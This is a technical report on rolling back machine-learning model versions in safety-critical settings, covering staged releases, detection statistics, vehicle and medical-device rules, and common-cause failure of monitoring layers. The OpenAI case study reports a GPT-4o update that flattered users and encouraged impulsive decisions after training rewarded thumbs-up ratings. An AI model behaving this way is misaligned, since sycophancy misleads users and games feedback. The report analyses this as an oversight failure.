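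A version number alone is weak evidence that two parts will work together. Qin and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of software library releases broke compatibility despite their version labels.

### Standby copies, staged releases and silent versions

Operators can prepare for a roll-back in several ways, which differ in speed and in how much the operators learn about a new version before it can hurt anyone.

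The fastest method is to keep a standby version on the machine. If both networks are already in memory, the truck can switch from one to the other between two camera images. Control code can also be changed while it runs. Qin and colleagues mention LITHE, a system that links new code into a control loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting it. A standby version takes up memory, and the operator can usually return to only one earlier version. The standby package also has to be kept compatible with the camera and control software whenever they change, or it will fail when the operator needs it.

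A *fleet-wide replacement* sends the chosen version from a server to all 50 trucks. It is slower, but it can use any version in the archive. Because every truck receives the same version, they all behave alike afterwards, but a wrong choice affects them all at once.

A *staged release* limits that danger by giving a new version to a few machines first. If a measured value crosses a limit, the system automatically restores the old version. On two trucks with 200 missions a day in total, a rise in emergency stops from 2 to 10 percent of missions is easy to notice because it means 20 stops a day instead of 4. Failures to detect people can take longer to appear. The two trucks encounter people only about four times a day, or 28 times a week, so even if the new version misses one person in 100, there is a 75 percent chance that the first week passes without a miss.

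*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that changes the input data of models that rank advertisements, not the model versions. The system withdraws an input gradually, by 1 to 5 percent a day in large rollouts, and automatically pauses or reverses the change when monitored values exceed their limits. This avoided 50 to 55 percent of the loss in online performance caused by removing an input all at once.

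Reversing the rollout immediately restores the original inputs without retraining. But the models keep training on the reduced inputs during the rollout, so they have already begun to adapt to the missing data when it is restored. Returning fully to the earlier state would also require restoring the earlier weights.

In *silent operation*, also called shadow deployment, the new version processes the same images as the old one, but only the old version controls the truck. Because the new version can't cause an accident, it can run on all 50 trucks from the start. In a week, it would take part in about 700 encounters instead of 28, and if it missed one in 100, it would miss about seven. People then check the images on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on one image in 1,000, each truck produces 72 images to check per hour. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions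 make.

Silent operation suits a network that only interprets images. It is less informative for a version that steers, because the machine never goes where the new version would have taken it. According to Qin and colleagues, a robot with one set of motors can't carry out commands from two versions at once, so the silent version has to act in a simulator that runs in parallel.

The same arrangement also works after an upgrade. If version 6 keeps running silently behind version 7, it is ready to take over again, and the operator has recent evidence of how it would behave in current warehouse conditions.

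The operator can also send only flagged requests to another version. When the detector flags an image in version 7, version 6 can process it too, and the truck stops if either version finds a person. The newer network still handles most images on its own. In a chat service, users might notice that one reply takes longer or differs in style from the rest of the conversation. The method depends entirely on the flag, so if the detector raises no alarm for the reflective suit, version 6 never receives the image.

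Poretschkin and colleagues suggest another way to use two versions together when further training makes a model forget what it had learned, which is to take a weighted sum of their outputs. If version 6 gives a crouching person a score of 0.9 and version 7 gives 0.3, equal weights produce 0.6, which may be enough to stop the truck. Averaging also brings back some of the false stops for shiny pallets.

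### Roll-back in the Fraunhofer catalog

The catalog treats roll-back mainly as a question of backup. Under integrity and availability, Poretschkin and colleagues require measures against the loss of training data and trained models. They add that it should be possible to return to the last version at any time, particularly for models that learn incrementally. A separate measure is a procedure for restoring the AI component after a failure or an unwanted change, if necessary from the stored weights and architecture. For the truck, restoring only the weights and architecture would leave out the detector and its threshold.

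The catalog lists roll-back as a reaction in only one case, under integrity and availability. Attackers who have obtained a model's weights can use them to design inputs that force a particular output. Poretschkin and colleagues mention retraining the model or returning to a previous version as ways to reduce this risk. Returning to a previous version helps only if the attackers don't also have the older weights and if inputs designed for the newer model don't fool the older one.

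Other parts of the catalog list measures that a roll-back needs. Under reliability, developers should save the new training data and the model version after each round of incremental training, and test the model on both old and new data. Saving each version lets them go back further than the last one. Under transparency, they should document the exact versions of the software libraries and the formats at every interface.

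The catalog does not list roll-back as a reaction under either error interception at model level or functional safety. Its division of damage helps explain why. Integrity and availability mainly covers the operator's losses, which are often financial, while functional safety covers physical harm. The truck operator, however, wants version 6 back to prevent an injury. The closest provision is a reliability measure on regular reviews. If a model no longer meets its targets, the developers must, where necessary, start a process to update the application or shut it down in a controlled way. They must also make sure that error interception and functional safety cover the relevant scenarios. Restoring version 6 could count as an update under this measure, but the designer has to make that connection.

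One way is to extend the table that assigns a reaction to every detection:

| Detection | Immediate reaction | Decision about the version |
|---|---|---|
| One truck reports unfamiliar images | Slow to 1 m/s | None |
| Ten trucks report them within an hour | Keep the fleet out of shared aisles | Test stored versions on the saved images |
| Network misses a person | Stop the truck, keep the others out of shared aisles | Return if an earlier version detects the person and passes all other tests |
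| Self-test fails after an update | Keep the truck locked | Return automatically |

Only the case in the last row allows an automatic return, because the failed test follows directly from the update and the truck is already stationary. In the other cases, someone must first establish that the model version caused the problem.

### Failed updates under UN Regulation 156

Road vehicle makers have binding rules for parts of this procedure. Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles that allow software updates. The official Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), requires manufacturers to have a process for unambiguously identifying every software version, along with its checksums or similar data and the matching hardware. Before releasing an update, they must confirm that it is compatible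 with the last known configuration of the target vehicles. They must also record the configuration of approved systems before and after the change. The regulation doesn't apply to warehouse trucks, but a truck maker could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, lists restoration among the requirements, while the software company itemis describes the required result as a safe state. If the old version is damaged too, a car that can't restore it may still be safe if it does not start. UNECE defines a safe mode as a way of operating after a fault without an excessive level of risk. As a precaution against failure, Zastrow also states that an update may run only when the vehicle has enough power to complete it.

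These provisions concern the installation. Version 7 installed correctly on every truck and then failed to detect a person, so it would not count as a failed update under them. A carmaker in the same position would have to decide separately to withdraw the version, and would be wise to treat the return as a new update, with its own compatibility check and records. Some returns can't happen remotely, because UNECE allows an over-the-air update that requires a complex step, such as recalibrating a sensor, only in the presence or under the control of someone competent to perform that step.

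The rules may become more detailed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a UNECE working group met in September 2025 and discussed changes to the certificates for a new series of amendments, which may force manufacturers to adapt their update management. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* identifies ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard.

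### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device with AI can submit a plan for future changes with its application to market the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews the plan and the application together. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact.

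The agency's summary of the guidance doesn't mention reverting to an earlier version, but doing so would fit into the plan's structure. A maker of software that finds tumours in scans could specify which drop in accuracy triggers a return, how staff test the restored version, and what happens to patients whose scans the withdrawn version has already assessed. The last point has no equivalent in the truck example, and it matters because restoring an old model doesn't correct a diagnosis that a doctor has already acted on.

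### A staged upgrade with a way back

In a procedure published in April 2026, Qin and colleagues plan the return to an earlier version before the upgrade begins. The procedure is for robots that receive new versions of individual skills, such as gripping an object, while the software that plans the robot's tasks stays the same. Each new version starts as a candidate and has to pass four compatibility checks. The examples in the table apply these checks to the truck.

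| Check | Question for the truck | Consequence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Does version 7 still output distances in metres? | Rejection |
| Policy | Do the existing rules cover everything it may do? | Rejection or review, depending on the environment |
| Behaviour | Do its results arrive late more often? | Tests and silent operation only |
| Recovery | Can the truck return to version 6 or stop safely? | Activation only with monitoring tied to roll-back |

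The behaviour check compares six quantities between the old and the new version: success rate, duration, repeated attempts, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. A higher success rate can't make up for a sharp rise in violations. If a new gripping skill succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, up from 80, but exceeds the force limit in 5 percent, up from 1, the check marks it as suspicious.

The consequence for recovery problems is less convincing. If version 6 no longer loads, monitoring would trigger a return to it that can't work. Qin and colleagues also allow the verdict "incompatible". The truck maker should use that verdict here and reject the upgrade.

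The checks are the second of seven stages. In the first, the developers register the candidate with its origin, permissions and estimated risk. In the third, the candidate runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where the developers add noise and delays and make tools fail. In the fourth, it runs silently beside the active version on live inputs. The fifth stage is activation, which depends on the surroundings, so the same version may get full control in a simulation, limited control on a real robot and no control where people are present.

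The sixth stage, monitoring, can leave the new version running, restrict it, refer the case to a person or start the seventh stage, the roll-back. Qin and colleagues distinguish three forms of withdrawal. A hard roll-back removes the new version immediately and restores the old one. A soft demotion sends the new version back to the sandbox or to silent operation, where it can still supply data. A profile demotion restricts it to lower-risk environments, so version 7 could keep driving in a hall without people while version 6 takes over the shared aisles.

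Web companies have long used similar stages, but their roll-backs are simpler because they can run both versions at once and direct visitors back to the old one. After a robot returns to an earlier version, the system also has to check that its rules still suit that version. If the operator raised the trucks' top speed because version 7 recognised people from further away, the old speed limit has to return with version 6.

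Before an upgrade, Qin and colleagues check whether the old version can still be loaded. That result may be out of date after a truck has run the new version for six months. The truck's maker should therefore repeat the check after every change to the camera, the brakes or the software libraries.

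## When returning to an earlier version helps

A roll-back changes the model but not the cameras, the warehouse or the people in it, so it can fix only problems that the newer version introduced. Many alarms have other causes. In those cases, rolling back does not help, and the operator may lose a better model.

### Causes that an older version cures

The operator can narrow down the cause by checking how many trucks raise the alarm and whether it started with an update.

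| Cause | Typical pattern | Does an older version help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | All updated trucks, from the day of installation | Yes | Roll-back, then a corrected version |
| Harmful further training | All trucks with the retrained model, often gradually | Yes, if it dates from before the damage | Roll-back, then retraining on better data |
| Concept drift | Many trucks, without an update | Hardly ever | Retraining on recent data |
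| Defect in both versions | All trucks, before and after the update | No | Limits on operation until a correction exists |
| Broken sensor | One truck | No | Repair |
| Single odd input | One truck, once | No | Slowing down or stopping |

If version 7 has been running since January and the operator issues staff with new jackets in March, version 6 is unlikely to recognise the jackets any better, because it learned from even older photographs. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software. Reverting a web service restores a state known to work, but a learned skill depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. An older version can help if earlier conditions return. For example, if version 5 dates from last winter, it may suit the padded coats that staff put on again in November.

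A defect can also persist through many versions. In October 2020, Tesla released driver-assistance software with a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass slowly through stop signs without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Tesla decided in January 2022 to disable the function, and did so with a newer release. Removing it by rolling back would have required software more than 15 months old, without any of the corrections made since.

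The pattern in the table can mislead when two things change at once. If the technicians install version 7 on the same Monday as new lamps, all trucks may raise alarms from that day whether the cause is the new version or the lamps. Running the saved images through version 6 helps to identify the cause. If version 6 fails on the same images, returning to it won't help.

A good result for version 6 on the saved images is weaker evidence than it seems, because those images show people whom version 7 missed. If both versions miss one person in 100, but mostly different people, version 6 will detect nearly all the people version 7 missed and look much better, even though it is no better overall. The developers also need to compare the versions on images chosen without regard to version 7's errors, such as a random sample from the past week.

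### What comes back with the old version

The operator expects version 6 to stop needlessly for shiny pallets, but it may also have defects that are harder to remember. If the developers corrected 12 faults between the two versions, the roll-back brings back all 12, including any that nobody associates with the current alarm.

Security holes can return in the same way. Suppose the package for version 7 also included a newer image-processing library that fixed a hole through which attackers could take over the truck's computer. Restoring the complete version 6 package would reopen that hole. It may by then be more dangerous, because the library's makers have published what they fixed and attackers can read it.

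The developers could combine the weights of version 6 with the newer library. But that combination has never run on a truck, so they would have to test it like any new version. If they expect to need such a combination, they can build and test it each time they replace the library.

### How long a worse version stays unnoticed

Before anyone can reverse a bad update, somebody has to notice that it is bad. Chance makes this difficult, because even an unchanged model has good and bad weeks. Suppose the old version makes an error in a share p₀ of missions and the new one in a larger share p₁. The number of missions needed to tell them apart is approximately

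n = (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The value z_α sets the risk of concluding that a version is worse when it is not, and equals 1.645 for a 5 percent risk in a one-sided test. The value z_β sets the *power* of the test, which is the chance of detecting a version that is worse, and equals 0.842 for 80 percent power.

If errors rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 missions, n is about 8,000. The fleet completes 5,000 missions a day, so the operator would know in under two days. During that time the trucks make about 16 errors instead of 8. (The formula is a little optimistic for such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 9,000 missions, which still takes less than two days.)

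Injuries are much rarer. If they rise from 1 to 2 per million missions, the same test needs about 8 million missions, or more than four years. By then the worse version has injured about 16 people, eight more than the old one would have, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the test has missed the difference. The table below applies the formula to other events the operator might count, assuming the trucks work around the clock.

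| Event | Old version | New version | Missions needed | Time for 50 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 20 per 1,000 missions | 40 per 1,000 missions | 390 | 2 hours |
| Error of any kind | 1 per 1,000 missions | 2 per 1,000 missions | 8,000 | 1.6 days |
| Overlooked person | 2 per million missions | 4 per million missions | 4 million | 2.2 years |
| Injury | 1 per million missions | 2 per million missions | 8 million | 4.4 years |

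Accepting more false alarms shortens the wait, but the test for injuries still takes too long. If the operator tolerates a 20 percent risk of reversing a harmless update, the test for ordinary errors needs about 4,100 missions, which takes less than a day, while the test for injuries takes more than two years.

A drastic deterioration shows up sooner. If the new version injures ten people per million missions instead of one, the operator could roll back after the second injury. This rule has an 80 percent chance of triggering within 300,000 missions, which is 60 days. On average, the trucks would injure three people in that time, so no operator should accept a test that relies on counting injuries.

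The roll-back must therefore depend on earlier signs, and the most frequent one isn't always the best. Version 7 ended the needless stops for shiny pallets, so a monitor that counts emergency stops would have reported an improvement while the network was losing its ability to see people in reflective clothing. A sharp fall in stops deserves an investigation as much as a sharp rise. Signs that don't depend on the output of the new network are more trustworthy:

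- A person had to jump aside, pressed the emergency button or touched the bumper, and the log shows that the network had reported a free aisle.
- Version 6, running silently, detects a person whom version 7 misses, and somebody confirms this on the image.
- Version 7 fails on a fixed set of difficult images that version 6 handles.

One confirmed case of any of these is enough to restrict the fleet and to roll back to version 6 if it passes its tests. The operator doesn't need to know how much the injury rate has risen. Once a version has overlooked a clearly visible person, the operator has to justify keeping it in the warehouse rather than justify removing it.

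### A simulated robot that returns to its old skills

Qin and colleagues tested their staged upgrade procedure on a simulated robot arm that grips, aligns and places objects. For each skill, they prepared six useful upgrades and eight faulty ones. Some faulty versions changed the interface or required more permissions, while others made the arm move more aggressively or lacked functions needed for recovery. The researchers compared three ways of handling new versions over six upgrade rounds. They repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds, the starting values that determine a simulation's chance events. The figures given here are for the last round.

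| Treatment of new versions | Successful tasks | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Immediate replacement | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Staged checks | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations is unlikely to be due to chance. The published spread implies that each run counted as either completely safe or completely unsafe in that round, so 60 percent means nine of the 15 runs. In round four, it had been 100 percent. The percentage seems to depend heavily on which candidates came up in a given round, and it doesn't measure a steadily growing danger.

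The checks also removed more of the benefit than Qin and colleagues suggest. Immediate replacement raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points compared with never upgrading, while the staged procedure raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. With 15 runs, neither figure is precise.

To test the roll-back, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the robot with sensor noise, unfamiliar object positions, delayed motors or all three together. This test used only five seeds, with 48 roll-back attempts per seed. About 80 percent of the 240 attempts restored a safe, working state, and roughly 49 failed. The success rate was similar for all four kinds of disturbance, between 78 and 82 percent.

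The high success rate of the roll-back measures how often the system reached a safe state, not whether the old skill coped better with the disturbance. An older version doesn't repair a noisy sensor or a slow motor, and task success recovered only partially after the roll-back. The result is better evidence of how reliably the software can switch versions than of how often switching is the right response.

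The success rate of roll-backs fell from 80 to 58 percent without a check beforehand of whether a return would be possible, and to 52 percent without monitoring after activation. Qin and colleagues calculated the two lower figures from records of the complete procedure instead of running every variant from scratch, so the estimates don't capture all the ways the stages influence each other.

The experiment took place in simulation, where a program can instantly return the arm to an earlier position. A real arm would have to move back, and it might be holding a glass at the time. The researchers also designed the faults to violate the same properties that their checks examine, so these faults are easier to detect than ones that arise unplanned in training.

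### A rule that missed every fault in one run

The study of skill modules by Qin and colleagues compares a check before release with a reversal afterwards more directly. A simulated robot with two arms had to insert a peg into a hole, and its skills went through 13 rounds of training. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the new version with one that they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. They did this with four seeds, which gives 12 damaged versions for each of three policies:

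- Release every version.
- Test the new and the running version in 30 fresh attempts each, and release the new one only if its average score is no more than 10 percent lower.
- Release every version, but restore the previous one if performance falls more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds.

| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop on release |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 of 12 | 14.5% |
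| Check before release | 12 of 12 | None |
| Reverse after a 15% drop | 9 of 12 | 17.6% |

The rule caught all three damaged versions with three of the four seeds and none with the fourth, where performance fell by 9.5, 6.0 and 13.4 percent, all below the threshold. One robot would therefore have had no protection, though an operator who reads "nine out of 12" might expect every robot to miss a fault occasionally. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would have caught only one of that robot's three faults.

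Qin and colleagues also tested different amounts of damage. The rule never raised a false alarm on undamaged skills, but it also never reacted to mild damage, even when this reduced one robot's performance by an average of 12.7 percent. Setting the threshold at 15 percent means accepting such losses.

The roll-back also brought little improvement over doing nothing. With or without it, performance recovered after an average of 0.9 rounds, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. Only one of the 12 unprotected cases failed to recover within the observed period. A roll-back should help more on a truck whose model stays fixed between releases, because no further training would repair the damage.

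The check before release caught every damaged version, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen enough damage to clearly exceed the 10 percent limit. The rate at which it rejected undamaged versions is more informative. That rate averaged 22.5 percent, with 0, 0, 40 and 50 percent for the four seeds. Some of the rejected versions may really have been worse, since training can do harm even without added noise.

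### Checking before release and reversing afterwards

Qin and colleagues conclude that the check should come before the roll-back, because it examines a version that hasn't yet done any work. This order also helps with rare dangers, because the operator in the warehouse has to wait for people in unusual clothing to appear, whereas the developers can photograph 200 of them in an afternoon. If version 6 misses 2 percent of these people and version 7 misses 10 percent, the developers will see about 20 misses instead of 4 before any truck has the new version. Counting overlooked people in operation would take years to reveal a doubling.

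The check fails when nobody thinks to include photographs that would expose the fault. The developers of version 7 would have tested it on many shiny pallets, where it did well, and on people in ordinary workwear. An overall score wouldn't have shown the problem either. If one person in 10,000 wears reflective clothing, missing all of them lowers the network's detection rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. That drop wouldn't have exceeded the 10 percent limit before release or triggered the 15 percent rule afterwards.

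Unlike testing, rolling back a model can deal with faults the tests didn't include, but only after somebody or something has been exposed to them. Its usefulness depends on how easy the fault is to notice, which differed greatly between the roll-backs two companies have described.

### Tesla, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to cars in a limited test programme for its most advanced driver assistance. The next morning, customers reported collision warnings and sudden braking when there was no obstacle. Tesla's chronology is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

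The connection between two computer chips was interrupted when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of the chips had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran irregularly and sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles. As a result, the braking system could register a car driving normally as one coming closer.

Within hours, Tesla stopped the release for cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By the evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday the company decided to treat the matter as a recall covering 11,728 cars.

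Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The reports came from drivers rather than an automatic monitor, but a driver notices at once when a car brakes for no reason. The operator of the trucks can't rely on people noticing the fault, because a truck that fails to detect someone behaves exactly as it does in an empty aisle.

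The fault depended on a particular sequence of events. A test drive that started with the car fully awake wouldn't have triggered it. Testing the networks on stored video wouldn't have either, because the fault could occur even if the weights were correct. For the same reason, restoring only the older weights would have left the fault in place, so Tesla had to replace the software around them.

Switching off emergency braking removed the risk that a following car would hit a Tesla that braked for no reason, but it also took away protection in a real emergency. Returning to the earlier version could keep that protection, so it was the better choice wherever that version was available. Either measure was needed only for about a day, until the correction arrived. A quick roll-back gave Tesla's engineers time to find the cause, instead of guessing at a repair while cars were braking on the road.

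### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Many users liked this faulty behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened and why the company released the model anyway.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent two days watching user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

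Changing the instructions corresponds to slowing the trucks down. It was available at once and reduced the problem while the slower reaction got under way. But users had been talking to the faulty model for about three days before this first measure, compared with a night and a few hours at Tesla.

OpenAI traces the fault to further training that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. A roll-back can undo harmful further training of this kind, and the previous version did behave better.

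OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. No test before release measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the training. A model that has learned to please people will get good ratings from them, so the trial could hardly have exposed the fault. The truck operator would make the same mistake by judging version 7 on the number of needless stops, which its training was meant to reduce, and warehouse staff would probably have praised that version too.

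OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let behaviour problems block a release even if user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the update. The operator needs early signs like this one, which came before any user had the model and from people who weren't judging it by the measure used in training.

### Waymo, 2026: no good version to return to

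A roll-back was not an obvious fix for a problem with Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026. In April, six taxis drove past closure signs into planned roadworks on freeways around Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

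Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April, a day after five of the Phoenix incidents, and again on 19 May, a day after the seven in California. After each meeting it restricted freeway driving. It acted because a handful of cars had been in the wrong place, without waiting for injuries or a statistical comparison. From 16 June Waymo installed new software meant to recognise roadworks better and to slow the car when it might be in them. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

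The correction didn't last. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On 6 November the company updated its software to keep the cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

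California then barred the cars from its freeways, and days later Waymo announced two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that don't stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other concerns closed lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*), so the cars stayed off the freeways.

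Going back one version would have restored the Waymo software that produced the eight incidents in October and November, and going back to the spring would have restored the faults that led to the first recall. The summer version looks like a better candidate, because the incidents in the November recall began more than three months after freeway rides resumed. But it would have helped only if a later update caused the relapse. If the relapse happened because the cars were making more freeway trips in October, or meeting a different kind of roadworks, the summer version would have failed as well.

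Limiting operation doesn't require an answer to that question, because it keeps the cars away from the danger whatever the cause. It also let Waymo continue carrying passengers in cities. In April the company had used the same method for a different problem, flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that, while still working on the final remedy, Waymo stopped all affected vehicles from operating in additional conditions where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

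Such a limit is only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise where it applies. A freeway is marked on the map, so a car can avoid it reliably. Flooding is harder to predict, so Waymo had to exclude the conditions in which it was likely, rather than the floods themselves. The truck operator has to close whole aisles for the same reason, because a rule to avoid people in reflective suits would depend on the network that fails to detect them.

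## Several layers of protection and what makes them fail together

Closing an aisle protects people even if the network fails to detect them, because the closure does not rely on the network. Few of the truck's other protections are as independent. Each catches some of the errors that the others miss, but how much protection they give together depends on how often they fail for the same reason.

### Six layers in order of action

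Suppose the truck's maker has now added a laser scanner, which measures distances to obstacles. The truck then has these layers:

| Layer | What it works with | Needs an alarm from the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Camera image | No |
| Model-level detector | Image, features and outputs of the network | No, it raises this alarm |
| System-level monitors | Clock, position, laser scanner, network's outputs | No |
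| Reaction | Alarm from the detector or a monitor | Only if no monitor has raised one |
| Human intervention | A warning, or a person's own eyes | Not for someone in the aisle |
| Roll-back | Saved images and confirmed misses | No |

The first four layers act within about two seconds. Someone in the aisle can press the emergency button without waiting for an alarm, but a supervisor who waits for a warning on a screen depends on the earlier layers. Roll-back comes hours or days later and protects only people who encounter the trucks after that.

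Counting six layers overstates the protection. The detector and the reaction form a single path that fails if either part fails. The scanner provides a second path, but it relies on the same brakes. If those brakes fail in one emergency stop out of 10,000, adding detectors cannot make the automatic stop more reliable than that.

### The joint failure probability

Suppose the network misses one person in 1,000, and the detector misses 5 percent of these errors. Both layers fail with the probability

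P(both fail) = P(network misses) · P(detector misses, given that the network misses)

If the detector's failures have nothing to do with the cause of the network's error, the result is 0.001 · 0.05, or 5 in 100,000. But suppose that 10 percent of the network's errors also blind the detector, and that it misses 5 percent of the rest. With p for the network's miss rate, q for the detector's ordinary miss rate and β for the shared part,

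P(both fail) = p · (β + (1 − β) · q) = 0.001 · (0.10 + 0.90 · 0.05) = 0.000145

That is 14.5 in 100,000, almost three times as high. With 100 encounters a day, the fleet would miss someone without raising an alarm about once every 69 days instead of once every 200.

With these numbers, halving the shared part reduces joint failures more than any improvement in the detector's ordinary miss rate could. Cutting that miss rate from 5 to 1 percent reduces joint failures to 10.9 in 100,000. Cutting it to zero would still leave 10 in 100,000, because the detector would continue to miss the shared tenth of the network's errors. Halving the shared part to 5 percent reduces joint failures to about 9.8 in 100,000, even with the old detector.

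### The beta factor

In functional safety, the *beta factor* (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause and affect its redundant partners too. It splits the failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. Suppose two identical valves each fail to close once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. With a beta factor of 10 percent, both fail together about 100 times in a million.

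To estimate the β-factor with the method in IEC 61508, engineers answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity and staff training, and convert the total score into a value for β (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). The standard's values run from 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics and from 1 to 10 percent for field equipment such as sensors and valves, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*.

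Common-cause failures have been more frequent in the field than many engineers assumed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for equipment to which an industry handbook had assigned 5 to 7 percent. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5 percent to 12 percent, which makes the joint failure of a pair more than twice as likely. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment while others had many, so even a value based on real records may not suit the next site.

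Applying β to a neural network and its detector is an analogy. The annex that gives the method covers "hardware-related common cause failures", according to IEC's published table of contents, and answering its questions about cables and circuit boards won't show whether a reflective suit will fool both layers. Valves of one type also stay much the same for years, whereas retraining can change overnight what the network and its detector share. The 10 percent in the truck example is an assumption that the maker would have to test.

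### What the layers share

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a *coupling factor*, which lets the cause reach several components. In the contractor's accident, the suit was the cause. If a detector had been reading the same camera image, that image would have been the coupling factor. The maker can change what the layers have in common, even though the operator can't foresee every unusual garment.

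| Shared element | How both layers fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides the person from the network and the detector | A sensor that works differently |
| Training data | No layer has an example of a crouching person | Separate data and labelling rules |
| Network features | The network turns the suit into the features of an empty aisle, which look normal to the detector | A detector that doesn't use these features |
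| Computer | An overheated processor stops the network and its monitors | A separate unit that brakes when signals stop |
| Development team | The same people overlook the same case twice | Different teams |
| False assumption | Everyone assumes that people stand upright, so the scanner's beam passes over someone kneeling | A review of assumptions by outsiders |

Several of the remedies appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which recommends combining redundancy with diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensing. It also suggests formulating the problem in different ways. One network could detect people while another estimates how far the floor is clear.

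A second network doesn't help much when the image itself is bad. The two models in the monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues process the same picture. The monitor cut the share of people overlooked in accepted images by 56.6 percent on ordinary photographs, but by only 15.6 percent on pictures of bad weather. Part of that drop may come from the monitor's training, which didn't prepare it for such scenes, but the monitor still lost most of its value in conditions that also make the detector's work harder. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI agents that vote, where different models still fail together if they all judge the same faulty evidence.

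A monitor is less likely to fail together with the network it checks if it uses a second source of measurements rather than the same input. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes systems that check a network's output against laser measurements or a second camera. The laser is the better choice against glare, since a second camera may face the same light, but steam can block both a camera and a laser scanner. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce common weaknesses in performance but not eliminate them.

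### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that developing programs separately would make their failures independent. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a vote among their results decides the output. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red whenever the results differed, which catches every error except one that both programs make.

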